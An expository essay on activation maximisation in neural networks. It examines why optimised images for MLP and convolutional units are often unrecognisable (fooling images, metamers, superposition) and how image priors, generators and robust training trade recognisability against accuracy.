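Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the valid range, so the clearest MNIST images in the report could not be real digit images either. They again judged by eye that keeping pixels within that range gave worse images.

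The most serious trouble came with natural patches of 20×20 pixels, where the restarts no longer converged to a single image. The samples for one unit also fell into many different groups, and their average was no longer interpretable. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of the data and suspected that their methods had worked on MNIST and 12×12 patches because those data are simple. The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a 20×20 patch has only 400, but digits vary much less than patches of natural scenes. Convergence on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that restarts will converge on richer images.

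### Networks trained with labels

The 2009 report gives its results for networks trained with labels in one sentence, which describes similar observations: the searches converge, and the features seem more complicated in higher layers. The images appeared a year later in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2010), which compared two networks trained on distorted MNIST digits. One was a deep belief net trained with 2.5 million weight updates without labels and then 7.5 million with labels. The other was an ordinary MLP trained from random weights with 10 million updates, all with labels.

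In the pre-trained network, first-layer units seemed to detect strokes, second-layer units parts of digits and third-layer units entire digits. Later work still repeats this account. Feucht and Bau, for instance, attribute it to the 2009 report, which described only some pseudo-digits. Training with labels made little visible difference to the images, and most of the change was in the third layer.

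The MLP without pre-training produced images that had little in common with those of the pre-trained network. Its first layer still had localised features, but Erhan and colleagues described the second and third layers as "not as interpretable". People rarely discuss these images, although this network is the more relevant of the two today, because MLP classifiers are now normally trained from random weights, with labels throughout.

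It is hard to know how far this result generalises. The distorted-digit experiments used only one random initialisation of the weights, although the images for ordinary MNIST were similar. Training from random weights also worked badly at the time. In a separate experiment with up to 400 initialisations per design, average test error without pre-training rose beyond two hidden layers, and networks with five hidden layers failed to train. The unclear images may therefore partly reflect a network that had not learned its task well. The 2010 paper also warns that a single image cannot fully describe a nonlinear feature.

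Activation maximisation soon moved on to other networks. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) records its first use on a supervised deep convolutional network, one that classified photographs. But there was at least one later test on an MLP trained with labels, and it removed the uncertainty about the search. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, trained a very small ReLU network on MNIST, with three hidden layers of eight units each. It classified 93% of the test digits correctly. For each ReLU they wrote the weighted sum as

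weighted sum = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

where x is the unit's output, and they added an on/off variable that forces either x or s to be zero. This turns the whole network into a set of linear equations and inequalities plus 24 on/off choices for the hidden units. A standard solver can search through the choices and prove that no better image exists. It needed less than a second per unit.

The images that provably maximised activation had no recognisable pattern, so a failed search can't explain the lack of one. Gradient ascent did often fail, however. In a preliminary version of their work, Fischetti and Jo frequently used it without finding any image that gave an activation above zero.

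Their result undermines the 2009 images less than it seems to, because they optimized under a different constraint. They kept each pixel between 0 and 1 and put no limit on the norm, which pushes almost every pixel to pure black or pure white, as it does for a first-layer unit. For a third-layer unit in this network, there is always a best image with at most 16 grey pixels out of 784, one for each unit in the two layers below. Such an image can look like speckle even if the underlying template has a clear shape. With only eight units per layer to distinguish ten digits, each unit may also have had to serve several purposes.

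Recognisable structure can appear without layer-by-layer pre-training, at least on another task. *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* (2012) describes MLPs trained to turn noisy 17×17 image patches into clean ones. They had two or four hidden layers of 2,047 units each. Gradient ascent started from noise centred on zero, with a limit on the input's norm, and produced structured images for units in the last hidden layer.

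Unlike in a digit classifier, each unit in the last hidden layer of these networks has one outgoing weight for every output pixel, so the weights form a picture of what the unit adds to the cleaned patch. The optimised images strongly resembled these pictures, although the search doesn't use the outgoing weights. In the third of four hidden layers, switching on only one unit produced an output that also corresponded to that unit's optimised image. These matches are better evidence of what a unit does than an image that merely looks sensible. The first-layer weights looked noisier in the deeper networks even though those networks removed noise better, which supports the 2009 warning about judging a network by its first layer.

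A denoising network outputs an image, and each unit in its last hidden layer contributes part of that image. The autoencoders of 2009 learned from a very similar task, restoring corrupted images. A digit classifier outputs only ten scores, so its hidden units can be useful without responding most strongly to anything that looks like part of a digit.

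## Why are the images so often unrecognisable?

Unrecognisable optimised images come in three kinds. Some look like noise, such as the speckle that Fischetti and Jo found with their exact solver. Some are structured but unfamiliar, with clear stripes, bars or blobs that nobody could identify as a depiction of anything. Others blend several patterns, each of which might be familiar alone. The kinds overlap, because a blend of enough patterns looks like noise. At least four causes can produce such images, and several may affect the same unit.

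### The search can leave the training distribution

Training adjusts a network's responses to the training images and to inputs like them, and its responses to everything else are a by-product. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassifies only 0.94% of MNIST test digits. They used an evolutionary search instead of gradient ascent to look for images that LeNet would assign to each digit with high confidence. The search starts from random pixels, changes some of them at random and keeps the new image if LeNet's confidence in any digit beats the previous record for that digit. In fewer than 50 generations, every run found images for all ten digits that looked like television static and got at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues call them *fooling images*.

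In a second version, a small evolving program computed each pixel's brightness from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The results were structured but unfamiliar. Images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half. So the images did contain parts of the digit that help to tell it from the other nine. Nguyen and colleagues think this is the main explanation. A classifier learns how probable each digit is given an image, but not how probable the image itself is, so its output does not penalise an image for being unlike any digit.

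Some of what the search exploits is specific to one network. A second LeNet, trained from different random weights, gave about 46% of the structured images the same label as the first, compared with about 10% expected from random guessing. Both networks were over 99% confident for about 27% of the images. Retraining with an eleventh class for fooling images didn't solve the problem. After 15 rounds of retraining and searching again, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones with 99.99% confidence.

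These results concern the output units of a convolutional network. A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, covers fully connected ReLU networks too. Take any image x and multiply it by a growing number α. The path crosses only finitely many regions, and because each region is convex, it can't return to one it has left. Eventually it stays in a single region, where the score of each class is

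score = α(v·x) + a

with v the template for that class and a a constant. The gap between the top class and the runner-up then grows in proportion to α, so the top probability approaches 1. This works for almost every x, including noise. The same reasoning applies to a hidden unit: if v·x is positive in the final region, its activation grows without limit. A high activation is therefore no sign that an input resembles the training data.

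The theorem assumes that pixel values can grow without limit, so it doesn't strictly apply to valid images or to a search with a fixed norm. In practice, networks can become highly confident at much smaller values. Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by α and fed it to a LeNet trained on MNIST. The median α needed for 99.9% confidence was only 1.5. When they forced the scaled noise back into the valid pixel range, 98.7% of the images still got more than 95% confidence. They also started from smoothed noise, for which the average confidence was 46%, and used a gradient search to change each pixel by up to 0.3. The average confidence rose to 100%, slightly above the 99% for real test digits, but the images still had no digit-like structure.

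The same problem arises in recent work on layers inside a network. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searches for images that match a *concept vector*, a direction in a layer that represents something like "car" or "horse". It reports that a plain search often produces fine-grained artefacts similar to those in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the usual remedy, a hand-designed image prior, may introduce its own biases.

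A unit with a noise-like image may still have a sensible role on real digits, although the image does show that the unit can respond strongly to something far from the training data. Suppose the unit's template, in the region where the search ends, is s + n, where s is a stroke with norm 1 and n is speckle with norm 2, at right angles to s and to every real digit. For a real digit x, n·x is zero, so the response depends only on the stroke. Yet the norm-1 image that maximises the response is (s + n)/√5, and speckle makes up 80% of its squared norm. Ignoring the bias, the weighted sum is 2.24 for this image and 1 for the clean stroke.

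One source of speckle in MNIST is the pixels near the border that are black in every training image. The gradient for their weights is always zero, so the weights keep their random starting values unless training penalises large weights. Gradient ascent then changes these pixels according to those random values.

### Images that differ for people but not for the network

Fooling images show that a network can be confident about nonsense. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked a stricter question: can nonsense produce the same activations as a real photograph? They call such an image a *model metamer*, after a term from colour vision for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Their procedure was:

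1. Feed a natural image to the network and record all the activations at one layer.
2. Start from white noise and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the noise produces nearly the same activations at that layer.
3. Keep the result only if the activations match far better than those of random pairs of images, and the network assigns both images to the same class.
4. Show it to people and ask them to choose one of 16 categories.

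If the activations match at one layer, they match at every later layer as well, because later layers receive nothing else.

The first experiment had 22 participants and used five image classifiers. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and at the latest layers they were close to chance, which is about 6% with 16 options. The networks recognised these metamers as well as they recognised the original photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. A second experiment, with 21 participants and five networks trained on larger datasets, gave the same result. Metamers from networks trained without labels were little easier to recognise. A failure to match the original activations can't be the reason, since the metamers' activations typically had correlations close to 1 with those of the original, and the quality of the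 match didn't predict whether people recognised the image.

Activation maximisation constrains only one unit, while a metamer has to reproduce the activations of a whole layer. If images that look like noise can satisfy the constraint on a whole layer, even more of them can satisfy a constraint on one unit.

Much of this noise seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people were better at recognising a network's metamers if other networks could recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) then generated metamers for several convolutional networks at once, switching between the networks every few steps. Metamers from the late layers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but the joint ones could look natural.

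The search method also affects how recognisable the images are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a search without gradients to find images that a layer treats as equivalent to a photograph. For late layers of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the images were further from the original photograph. So some equivalent images are recognisable, but gradient descent from noise tends not to find them. Changes to training can help too, but none of the strategies in the 2023 experiments fully closed the gap between people and networks, according to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

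For a small MLP, we can construct exact metamers with algebra. The University of Washington network has 784 input pixels and 16 units in its first layer. The later layers depend on the image only through 16 weighted sums of its pixels, so the image can change in at least 768 independent directions without affecting those sums. If we remove the part of random noise that affects them, 768/784 of its squared norm, or 98%, remains on average. Adding the remaining noise to a picture of a 7 leaves the output of every unit in the network exactly the same, however strong the noise is.

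An optimised image can also contain noise left over from the start of the search. Every gradient in this network is a weighted sum of the 16 first-layer weight images, so gradient ascent never changes the 98% of the starting noise that isn't a combination of them. Only the rescaling step shrinks that part. If the search stops early or has no limit on the norm, the final image can be mostly this noise. We can remove it without changing any activation by keeping only the part of the image that is a combination of the 16 weight images. A first layer with more than 784 units usually has no directions in which the image can change without ever affecting the activations, although it can have some locally when many of its units are off.

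Conversely, small changes that people barely notice can greatly affect a network's output. Fischetti and Jo used their solver to find the smallest total pixel change that would make their tiny MLP classify an image as a particular wrong digit, with a score at least 20% above any other. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. In a network like this, a few isolated specks in an optimised image could account for much of a unit's activation.

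A speckled image may therefore contain both remnants of the starting image and pixels that affect the unit's activation. Restarting the search from different images helps to separate them. If several searches reach the same maximum, the remnants differ between the resulting images, but the important specks stay in place. A unit whose image contains important specks may still respond normally to ordinary digits. A metamer, for example, looks like noise but produces the same activations as a photograph.

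### An MLP has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels

Shuffling the 784 pixels of every MNIST image in the same way makes the digits unreadable to people, but an MLP learns the task just as well, because its random starting weights are drawn from the same distribution for every pixel. Its weight images come out shuffled too. Any smoothness or stroke-like shapes in the weight images of an MLP trained on ordinary digits must therefore come from the data. The gradient of a second-layer unit is a sum of first-layer weight images, so graininess in the first layer can carry over to the images of deeper units.

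According to *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), a 2024 comparison of fully connected, locally connected and convolutional networks found that networks with more built-in structure need less data to reach a given performance.

Local filters can nevertheless emerge in a fully connected network. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units on artificial 28×28 images. They made each image from smooth random values z, which they pushed through a function that flattens out at both ends:

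pixel = ψ(gz)/Z

Here Z keeps the overall contrast constant. A large g gives patches with sharp edges, while a small g gives blurry images whose pixel values nearly follow a Gaussian distribution. The network distinguished images with coarse patches from images with fine ones with more than 98% accuracy. About half of the hidden units detected coarse patches and developed local weight images, with large weights in only one small area. The rest detected fine patches, and their weight images developed rapidly oscillating waves across the whole image.

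To measure localisation, they used the inverse participation ratio of the weights:

IPR = (sum of w⁴) / (sum of w²)²

The measure equals 1/k when k weights are equal and the rest are zero. It is about 0.001 for a weight image spread evenly over 784 pixels and 0.05 for one with 20 equal weights. It ignores where the pixels are, so one still has to look at the image to distinguish a compact patch from scattered dots.

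Ingrosso and Goldt then repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels but no sharp edges. Accuracy was only slightly lower, but no unit became local. Their analysis of a single unit explains why. Training changes its weights through two terms. The first depends on the average products of pairs of pixels and, if no position in the image is special, pushes the weights towards waves that extend across the whole image. The second depends on the part of the average products of four pixels that can't be predicted from the pairs. It pushes the weights towards local patches, but it is zero for Gaussian data. When Ingrosso and Goldt removed this second term from the equations, the local weights disappeared.

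Natural images seem to follow the same rule. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) compares two standard ways of extracting patterns from small photographs. The method that uses only pair correlations finds periodic patterns, while the one that looks for non-Gaussian patterns finds some that are local. The paper also studies how local weights emerge in a fully connected network when it is repeatedly trained and its smallest weights are deleted. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) continues the single-unit analysis by describing how a local weight image forms during training.

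It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary classifiers. Ingrosso and Goldt say that fully connected networks trained to classify images don't develop convolutional structure by themselves. Their own experiments used either a fresh image at every step or a very large fixed dataset, in one case with 100,000 images per input pixel, compared with about 77 for MNIST. But the label-trained MLP that Erhan and colleagues described in 2010 did have local features in its first layer, and the images from its deeper layers were still hard to interpret, so a lack of local filters can't be the whole explanation for that network.

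Adding noise to the training inputs is another way to get structured weights. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained an MLP with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reconstruct small colour photographs from noisy copies. Without noise, the first-layer weights looked random. Structure began to appear at a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and was clearest between 0.3 and 1.5. Some weight images were small striped patches, and others were spots inside a ring of the opposite sign. Both types resemble what neuroscientists find in the visual system, and the resemblance grew stronger with longer training.

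If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation σ, a unit's weighted sum has a random error with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Making the weights larger doesn't help, since signal and error grow together. The error matters less if the weights match a pattern that varies strongly across the dataset, and if a negative bias keeps the unit off for most inputs. Training moved the network toward both. Noise has a similar clarifying effect on bilinear digit classifiers, whose units multiply two weighted sums.

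This result has two limits. Earlier work had found striped filters in MLPs trained to remove noise from MNIST digits, but Bricken and colleagues point out that these could simply be stroke detectors. They also tested an MLP with three hidden layers, but its inputs were 256-number summaries from another network rather than pixels, so it provides no pictures of deep units. The MLPs in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 2* are better evidence about deep units, because the optimised images for units in their last hidden layer had structure.

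If an MLP was trained on clean images, a grainy picture may only mean that nothing in the training favoured a smooth one. The network that Bricken and colleagues trained without noise had random-looking weights and still produced the best reconstructions, although it also had the easiest task. Structured but unfamiliar images can also show useful features, such as the waves in Ingrosso and Goldt's network, which are sensible detectors of fine texture.

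### One unit may serve several features

Even a smooth, accurate image can be confusing if the unit responds to unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined the 50 inputs that most activated each unit in models that process images and text. One unit responded only to lamps, while another responded strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) notes that the optimised images of such units often mix unrelated objects and textures. *VITAL* (2025) shows four examples from ResNet50, a convolutional network.

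The usual explanation is *superposition*. If a network needs more features than it has units, it can store them as overlapping directions, so that each unit takes part in several. The search then has good reason to mix them. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is

0.8(d₁·x) + 0.6(d₂·x)

where d₁ and d₂ are two unrelated patterns, each with norm 1 and at right angles to each other. With the image norm fixed at 1, the first pattern alone gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.6. The best image is the blend 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, which gives 1.0. If 25 such patterns contribute equally, with weight 1 each, the blend gives 5 and any single pattern gives 1. But each pattern appears in the blend at only a fifth of its full strength, under 24 others, and a person would probably see noise.

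A unit that produces a noise-like image may still respond to many clear patterns, one at a time. But a blended image doesn't prove that the unit has several unrelated features. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a unit that responds to both human and lion faces, which are different but closely related. It also shows images for the class "bell pepper" with pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. A search that changes individual pixels can add another shiny green fragment more easily than it can assemble a whole pepper. In the fooling-image experiments, deleting repeated elements often lowered the network's confidence slightly, so the repeats did contribute, but they were copies of one feature.

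Real images can show which patterns activate a unit on their own. *DUNE* (2026) collects the image regions, rather than whole images, that activate a unit most strongly, and uses them to separate the unit's concepts. Collecting more regions brings in weaker activations and may reveal further concepts. An MLP has no units tied to particular regions, but one can show it each pattern in the blend by itself, as with the four-pixel network. Searching at a lower norm can also help if each pattern has its own threshold, but not if the patterns feed directly into one weighted sum, because the blend is then the best image at every norm.

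## Does making an image recognisable make it more accurate?

When activation maximisation produces an image that nobody can read, most researchers add an image prior. The simplest kind is a penalty:

x* = argmax h(x) − λR(x)

The penalty R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that x* is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(h(x) − λR(x)). Adding the penalty therefore amounts to assuming in advance that images follow a distribution proportional to exp(−λR(x)), and a different assumption gives a different picture of the same unit.

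An image can accurately show what produces a unit's highest possible response, or what makes the unit respond to inputs like its training data. Researchers add priors in the hope of improving the second kind of accuracy, but this usually reduces the first.

### Penalties, blurring and jitter

We can check how a prior affects the image for a first-layer unit, because we already know the correct image is the unit's weight image. The norm penalty λ‖x‖² returns this image, but a smoothness penalty, which sums the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, returns a different one.

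Take a unit whose weights are the sum of two patterns with equal norm, a broad wave that crosses the image once and a checkerboard of single pixels. Give the norm penalty and the smoothness penalty a weight of 1 each, and treat opposite edges of the image as joined. The best image then contains each pattern of the weights multiplied by

1 / (2(1 + e))

where e measures the pattern's roughness and is 0.05 for the wave and 8 for the checkerboard. The wave makes up about 99% of the finished image's squared norm. Yet the unit responds exactly as strongly to the checkerboard, and a viewer would never guess it.

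In 2015, Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image during the search. According to *Feature Visualization*, this is equivalent to penalising fine detail more than coarse detail, so it removes real edges along with noise. A bilateral filter blurs the image but preserves edges. Other researchers blur the gradient instead of the image. Fine detail then builds up more slowly, but it still appears if the gradient keeps adding it. Blurring the gradient doesn't change where the maxima are, though it can change which one the search reaches.

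Jitter works differently. Before each gradient step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so the search looks for

x* = argmax (average of h(τ(x)) over random transformations τ)

*Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, followed by small changes of scale, rotations of up to 5 degrees and another shift. For a first-layer unit of an MLP, random shifts replace the weight image with an average of shifted copies. Shifting by at most one pixel in each direction leaves the broad wave at 98% of its strength but cuts the checkerboard to a ninth of its strength. A convolutional network often tolerates small shifts, but an MLP may depend on exact positions, and random shifts would then remove accurate detail from the image.

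### Constraints on frequencies

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). The program can search over these waves instead of the pixels and favour the coarse ones early in the search. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) combines this with jitter and applies it to convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches.

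Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, went further with a method called MACO. They fix every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and search over the phases alone. Their reason is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. In symbols, the image is

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r holds the fixed magnitudes and φ the phases.

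Without MACO's random transformations, a first-layer unit responds most strongly when every wave in the image has the same phase as the matching wave in the unit's weights. The image's phases therefore come from the unit, and its magnitudes come from the photographs. If two units combined the wave and the checkerboard in proportions of 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, the wave would be equally strong in both units' images, and so would the checkerboard. A wave that is absent from a unit's weights still appears in its image at full strength, with its random starting phase.

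MACO also gains realism at the expense of class score. Fel and colleagues removed its random transformations one at a time when visualising the class units of a vision transformer. Removing random cropping raised the class score from 5.1 to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7. Each removal also moved the images further from real photographs of the class. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network. If a network relies on something odd, the image that reveals it may have to look unnatural.

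### Searching through an image generator

The strongest priors are themselves neural networks. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. Instead of changing pixels, the search changes the code:

y* = argmax h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The finished picture is G(y*), so the search can only find images that G can produce. Dosovitskiy and Brox, who also co-wrote this paper, had already trained G to rebuild photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a convolutional network. They trained it to make images that were close to the originals, produced similar activations and were hard for a second network, trained to detect fakes, to distinguish from real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs.

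The results looked almost real, but some of what they showed may have come from the generator rather than the unit. Suppose a unit in a digit classifier responds only to a horizontal bar near the top. A generator that draws only complete digits might produce a 7. It would add the slanting stroke because it can't draw a bar alone, and a viewer couldn't tell from the image that the unit responds only to the bar.

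Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator was overriding the network. They trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. To make the altered classes, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, respectively.

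That is good evidence that the generator doesn't determine everything in the images. But all three changes were large and affected whole classes, and the experimenters knew what to look for. The test provides little evidence about whether a particular stroke or eye in the image of a hidden unit comes from the unit. The generator also drew human and animal faces badly, even for hidden units that seemed to respond to them. And the images were worse for networks less like CaffeNet, so a poor image may reflect a mismatch between the network and the generator.

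### The case for strong priors

A serious reply from people who use strong priors is that an unconstrained search has so many possible images to choose from that it will nearly always find one the network never receives in use. *Feature Visualization* calls such images interesting but argues that understanding how networks behave in practice requires looking beyond them.

In the earlier example of a template made of a stroke and some speckle, using a smoothness penalty to remove the speckle would make the image reflect the unit's ordinary behaviour more accurately, because the speckle contributed nothing to the response to any real digit. For the checkerboard unit, the same penalty would make the image less accurate if real inputs contain fine texture, because it would hide half of what the unit uses.

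So a prior is justified if what it removes doesn't matter on real inputs. The cleaned-up picture doesn't show whether this is true, so a researcher has to measure it, for example by checking how much the removed pattern contributes to the unit's weighted sum on real images. *Feature Visualization* also warns that strong priors give more realistic images but can bring back misleading correlations. If all lawn mowers in the training photographs stand on grass, a good generator will tend to draw grass whether or not it contributes to the unit's activation.

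### Two current methods

*VITAL* (2025) adjusts a new image until its activations in earlier layers follow the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the unit. In a convolutional network, each filter produces one activation per position. The method sorts these activations for the new image and for the references, then penalises the squared differences between the two lists. This discourages repeated fragments, because twenty copies of an eye would produce too many high activations. Weak smoothness and norm penalties remove leftover noise.

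For a hidden unit, the references are the image patches that activate it most. These patches often share a background, so the method weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit. For a class unit, the references are random photographs of that class.

The resulting images are far easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, correctly classified 67% of those made from ResNet50, compared with 69% of real photographs and 13% of MACO images. ResNet50 put only 29% of the MACO images in the intended class, even though MACO had raised the score for that class. The images apparently raised the scores for other classes too.

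But recognisability is weak evidence of accuracy here. In the basic version for class units, the loss contains neither the unit's score nor its incoming weights, so the method would produce the same picture of a candle for the "candle" unit even if the output layer's weights were shuffled. The picture summarises how the earlier layers respond to photographs labelled as candles. For hidden units, the weighting ties the picture more closely to the unit, but the weighting can only be as good as the estimate of each contribution.

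EnergyDPS, the method that *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced in 2026, keeps the unit in the objective but draws samples instead of looking for a single best image. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation. Among all distributions with a given average activation, the one closest to p (by a standard measure called KL divergence) has the form

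q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

A larger β gives more weight to activation. Suppose a common image has probability 0.1 and activation 2, and a rare one has probability 0.001 and activation 5. At β = 1 the common image is five times as likely to appear in the samples. At β = 2 the rare one is four times as likely. Neither value is the correct one, so it makes sense to look at several.

To draw the samples, EnergyDPS uses a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps:

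1. Start from pure noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image.
3. Compute the gradient of the activation at that estimate.
4. Take one noise-removal step and add a small push along the gradient.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

The paper tests the method on DINOv3, a large vision model. Most of its targets are directions found by a form of dictionary learning, which represents a layer's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly four images shared a concept, for 100 random directions and with activations at roughly the same level. All six gave EnergyDPS a higher average than MACO, although for one person the gap was only 0.13 on a scale from 1 to 4. But a clear shared concept isn't necessarily the right one, since a generator that could draw only faces might score highly for every unit.

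The paper reports a test with a diffusion model trained only on faces. One automatic measure of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. Neither measures whether the content is right, but the paper concludes that an explanation holds only relative to the chosen prior. It also acknowledges that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

For one direction, samples with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and only samples with high activation reliably contained a tennis ball, so looking only at the maximum would have missed the court. The prior still left most individual hidden units unclear. An AI model gave a passing score for clarity to 74% of the learned directions but only 28% of individual units.

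### A test with known answers

It would help to try the search on something when we already know what it responds to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) comes close. TRIBE v2 uses the activations of a video network to predict brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Neuroscientists have long known roughly what several visual areas respond to, and the experiment targeted seven of them, with five restarts of 3,000 steps for each. The search maximised the average predicted activation in the target area minus the average elsewhere, with a small penalty on the strength of the waves.

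| Target area | Known preference | Optimised images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 to V4 (four areas) | small edges in V1, curves and shape fragments by V4 | patterns grow larger and more organised from V1 to V4 |
| MT | motion | streaks, like a photograph of something moving |
| FFA | faces | eyes, noses and mouths in all five restarts |
| PPA | scenes and buildings | parallel straight lines, no recognisable scene |

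The best image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and −0.02 for noise, but the strongest restart was not clearly the most face-like. Nguyen and colleagues had also found no correlation between activation and recognisability with their generator. People often tune priors by trying many settings and keeping those that give the best-looking images, as Nguyen and colleagues did, which selects for appearance rather than for the unit's response.

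The evidence from the faces is weaker than it sounds. The researchers judged their own images by eye, knowing what each brain area should prefer. In the published grid, they also replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face their program had ever produced, and they call this replacement the cleanest face despite its lower activation. They used only one photograph and one drawing as comparisons. The known preferences are also those of the brain, while the search examines a model of it, so if the scene area yields only lines, the cause could be the search or the model.

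The program searched only a coarse 64×64 grid of waves, in grey, so the paper isn't quite right to call the method prior-free. Allowing colour raised the activation in the face area only from 0.339 to 0.343 and covered the face with fine coloured texture. In this case, the restriction to grey made the image much clearer and barely lowered the activation. Every study that uses a prior could report the activation with and without it, as this one does, to show how much the prior lowers it.

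### Changing the network instead

Another way to get clear images is to train a different network. In *adversarially robust* training, the network has to classify each image correctly even after the worst possible small change to its pixels:

minimise over weights: average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)]

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained a ResNet-50 in this way, then ran gradient ascent on units in its last hidden layer without any image prior. For a given unit, different starting images led to the same recognisable pattern, which also appeared in the test images that activated the unit most. The same search on an ordinary ResNet-50 produced images that looked meaningless.

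The stroke-and-speckle example suggests why. Suppose that unit is the whole classifier, with weights w = s + n, where the speckle n is at right angles to every real digit. Ordinary training never changes n, because every update to the weights is a combination of training images. But a pixel change of norm ε can lower the unit's weighted sum by ε‖w‖, which is 2.24ε with the speckle and ε without it. Robust training therefore favours removing the speckle, and without it the optimised image shows the stroke.

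Engstrom and colleagues object to image priors because they make it hard to separate the network's contribution from the prior's. Their own method avoids this problem, but they describe robust training as a prior on what the network learns. The resulting image is accurate for the robust network but reveals little about the ordinary one, whose units may respond to other things. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76% of test images correctly and the robust one 58%. When an attacker could alter the pixels, the figures were 0.1% and 35%. Someone free to choose a network might accept that trade, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use.

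In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) change the direction of the search rather than the image or the network. They replace the ones and zeros of the masks M₁ and M₂ in a ReLU network's gradient with values in between, reasoning that a slightly different input would have switched some units on or off. If the softening followed a normal curve, a unit half a standard deviation below its threshold would count 0.31 instead of 0. Ten steps with the softened gradient on ordinary photographs produced visible necks and beaks for the class "ostrich", while the true gradient gave mostly noise.

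Those searches started from photographs, which already supplied much of the natural look. A softened gradient can also add its own content, such as the animal faces in Linse and colleagues' "poncho" image. The method changes nothing for a first-layer unit, because there are no masks below it.

### What carries over to small digits

All of these experiments used networks for photographs or video, and none tested an MLP on MNIST. Only some of the priors would transfer easily.

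| Prior | What it presupposes | On 28×28 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Norm limit or penalty | nothing about content | works unchanged |
| Smoothness penalty or blur | neighbouring pixels are usually similar | usable if weak, since strokes are only a few pixels wide |
| Jitter | small shifts don't matter | one pixel at most; 16 pixels is more than half the image |
| Fixed wave magnitudes | images share a typical mix of coarse and fine detail | needs averages from digits, not photographs |
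| Generator or diffusion model | a model of similar images | needs one trained on digits |
| Matching reference activations | many positions per filter | each unit has one activation per image, so only averages remain to match |

Some remedies for photographs also address a problem that MLPs don't have. *Feature Visualization* attributes much of the fine noise to the way convolutional networks skip or pool positions, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Fel and colleagues found too much fine detail in images from a vision transformer, but not in images from older networks such as LeNet. Noise from an MLP may have another source, such as the untrained weights of border pixels.

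A generator trained on digits would present the same choice that Erhan and colleagues faced in 2009, between whole digits from sampling and parts of digits from activation maximisation. Its images would show which digits go with a high activation. But if a unit detects a short bar, the bar would be hard to pick out, because the generator would draw a complete digit around it.

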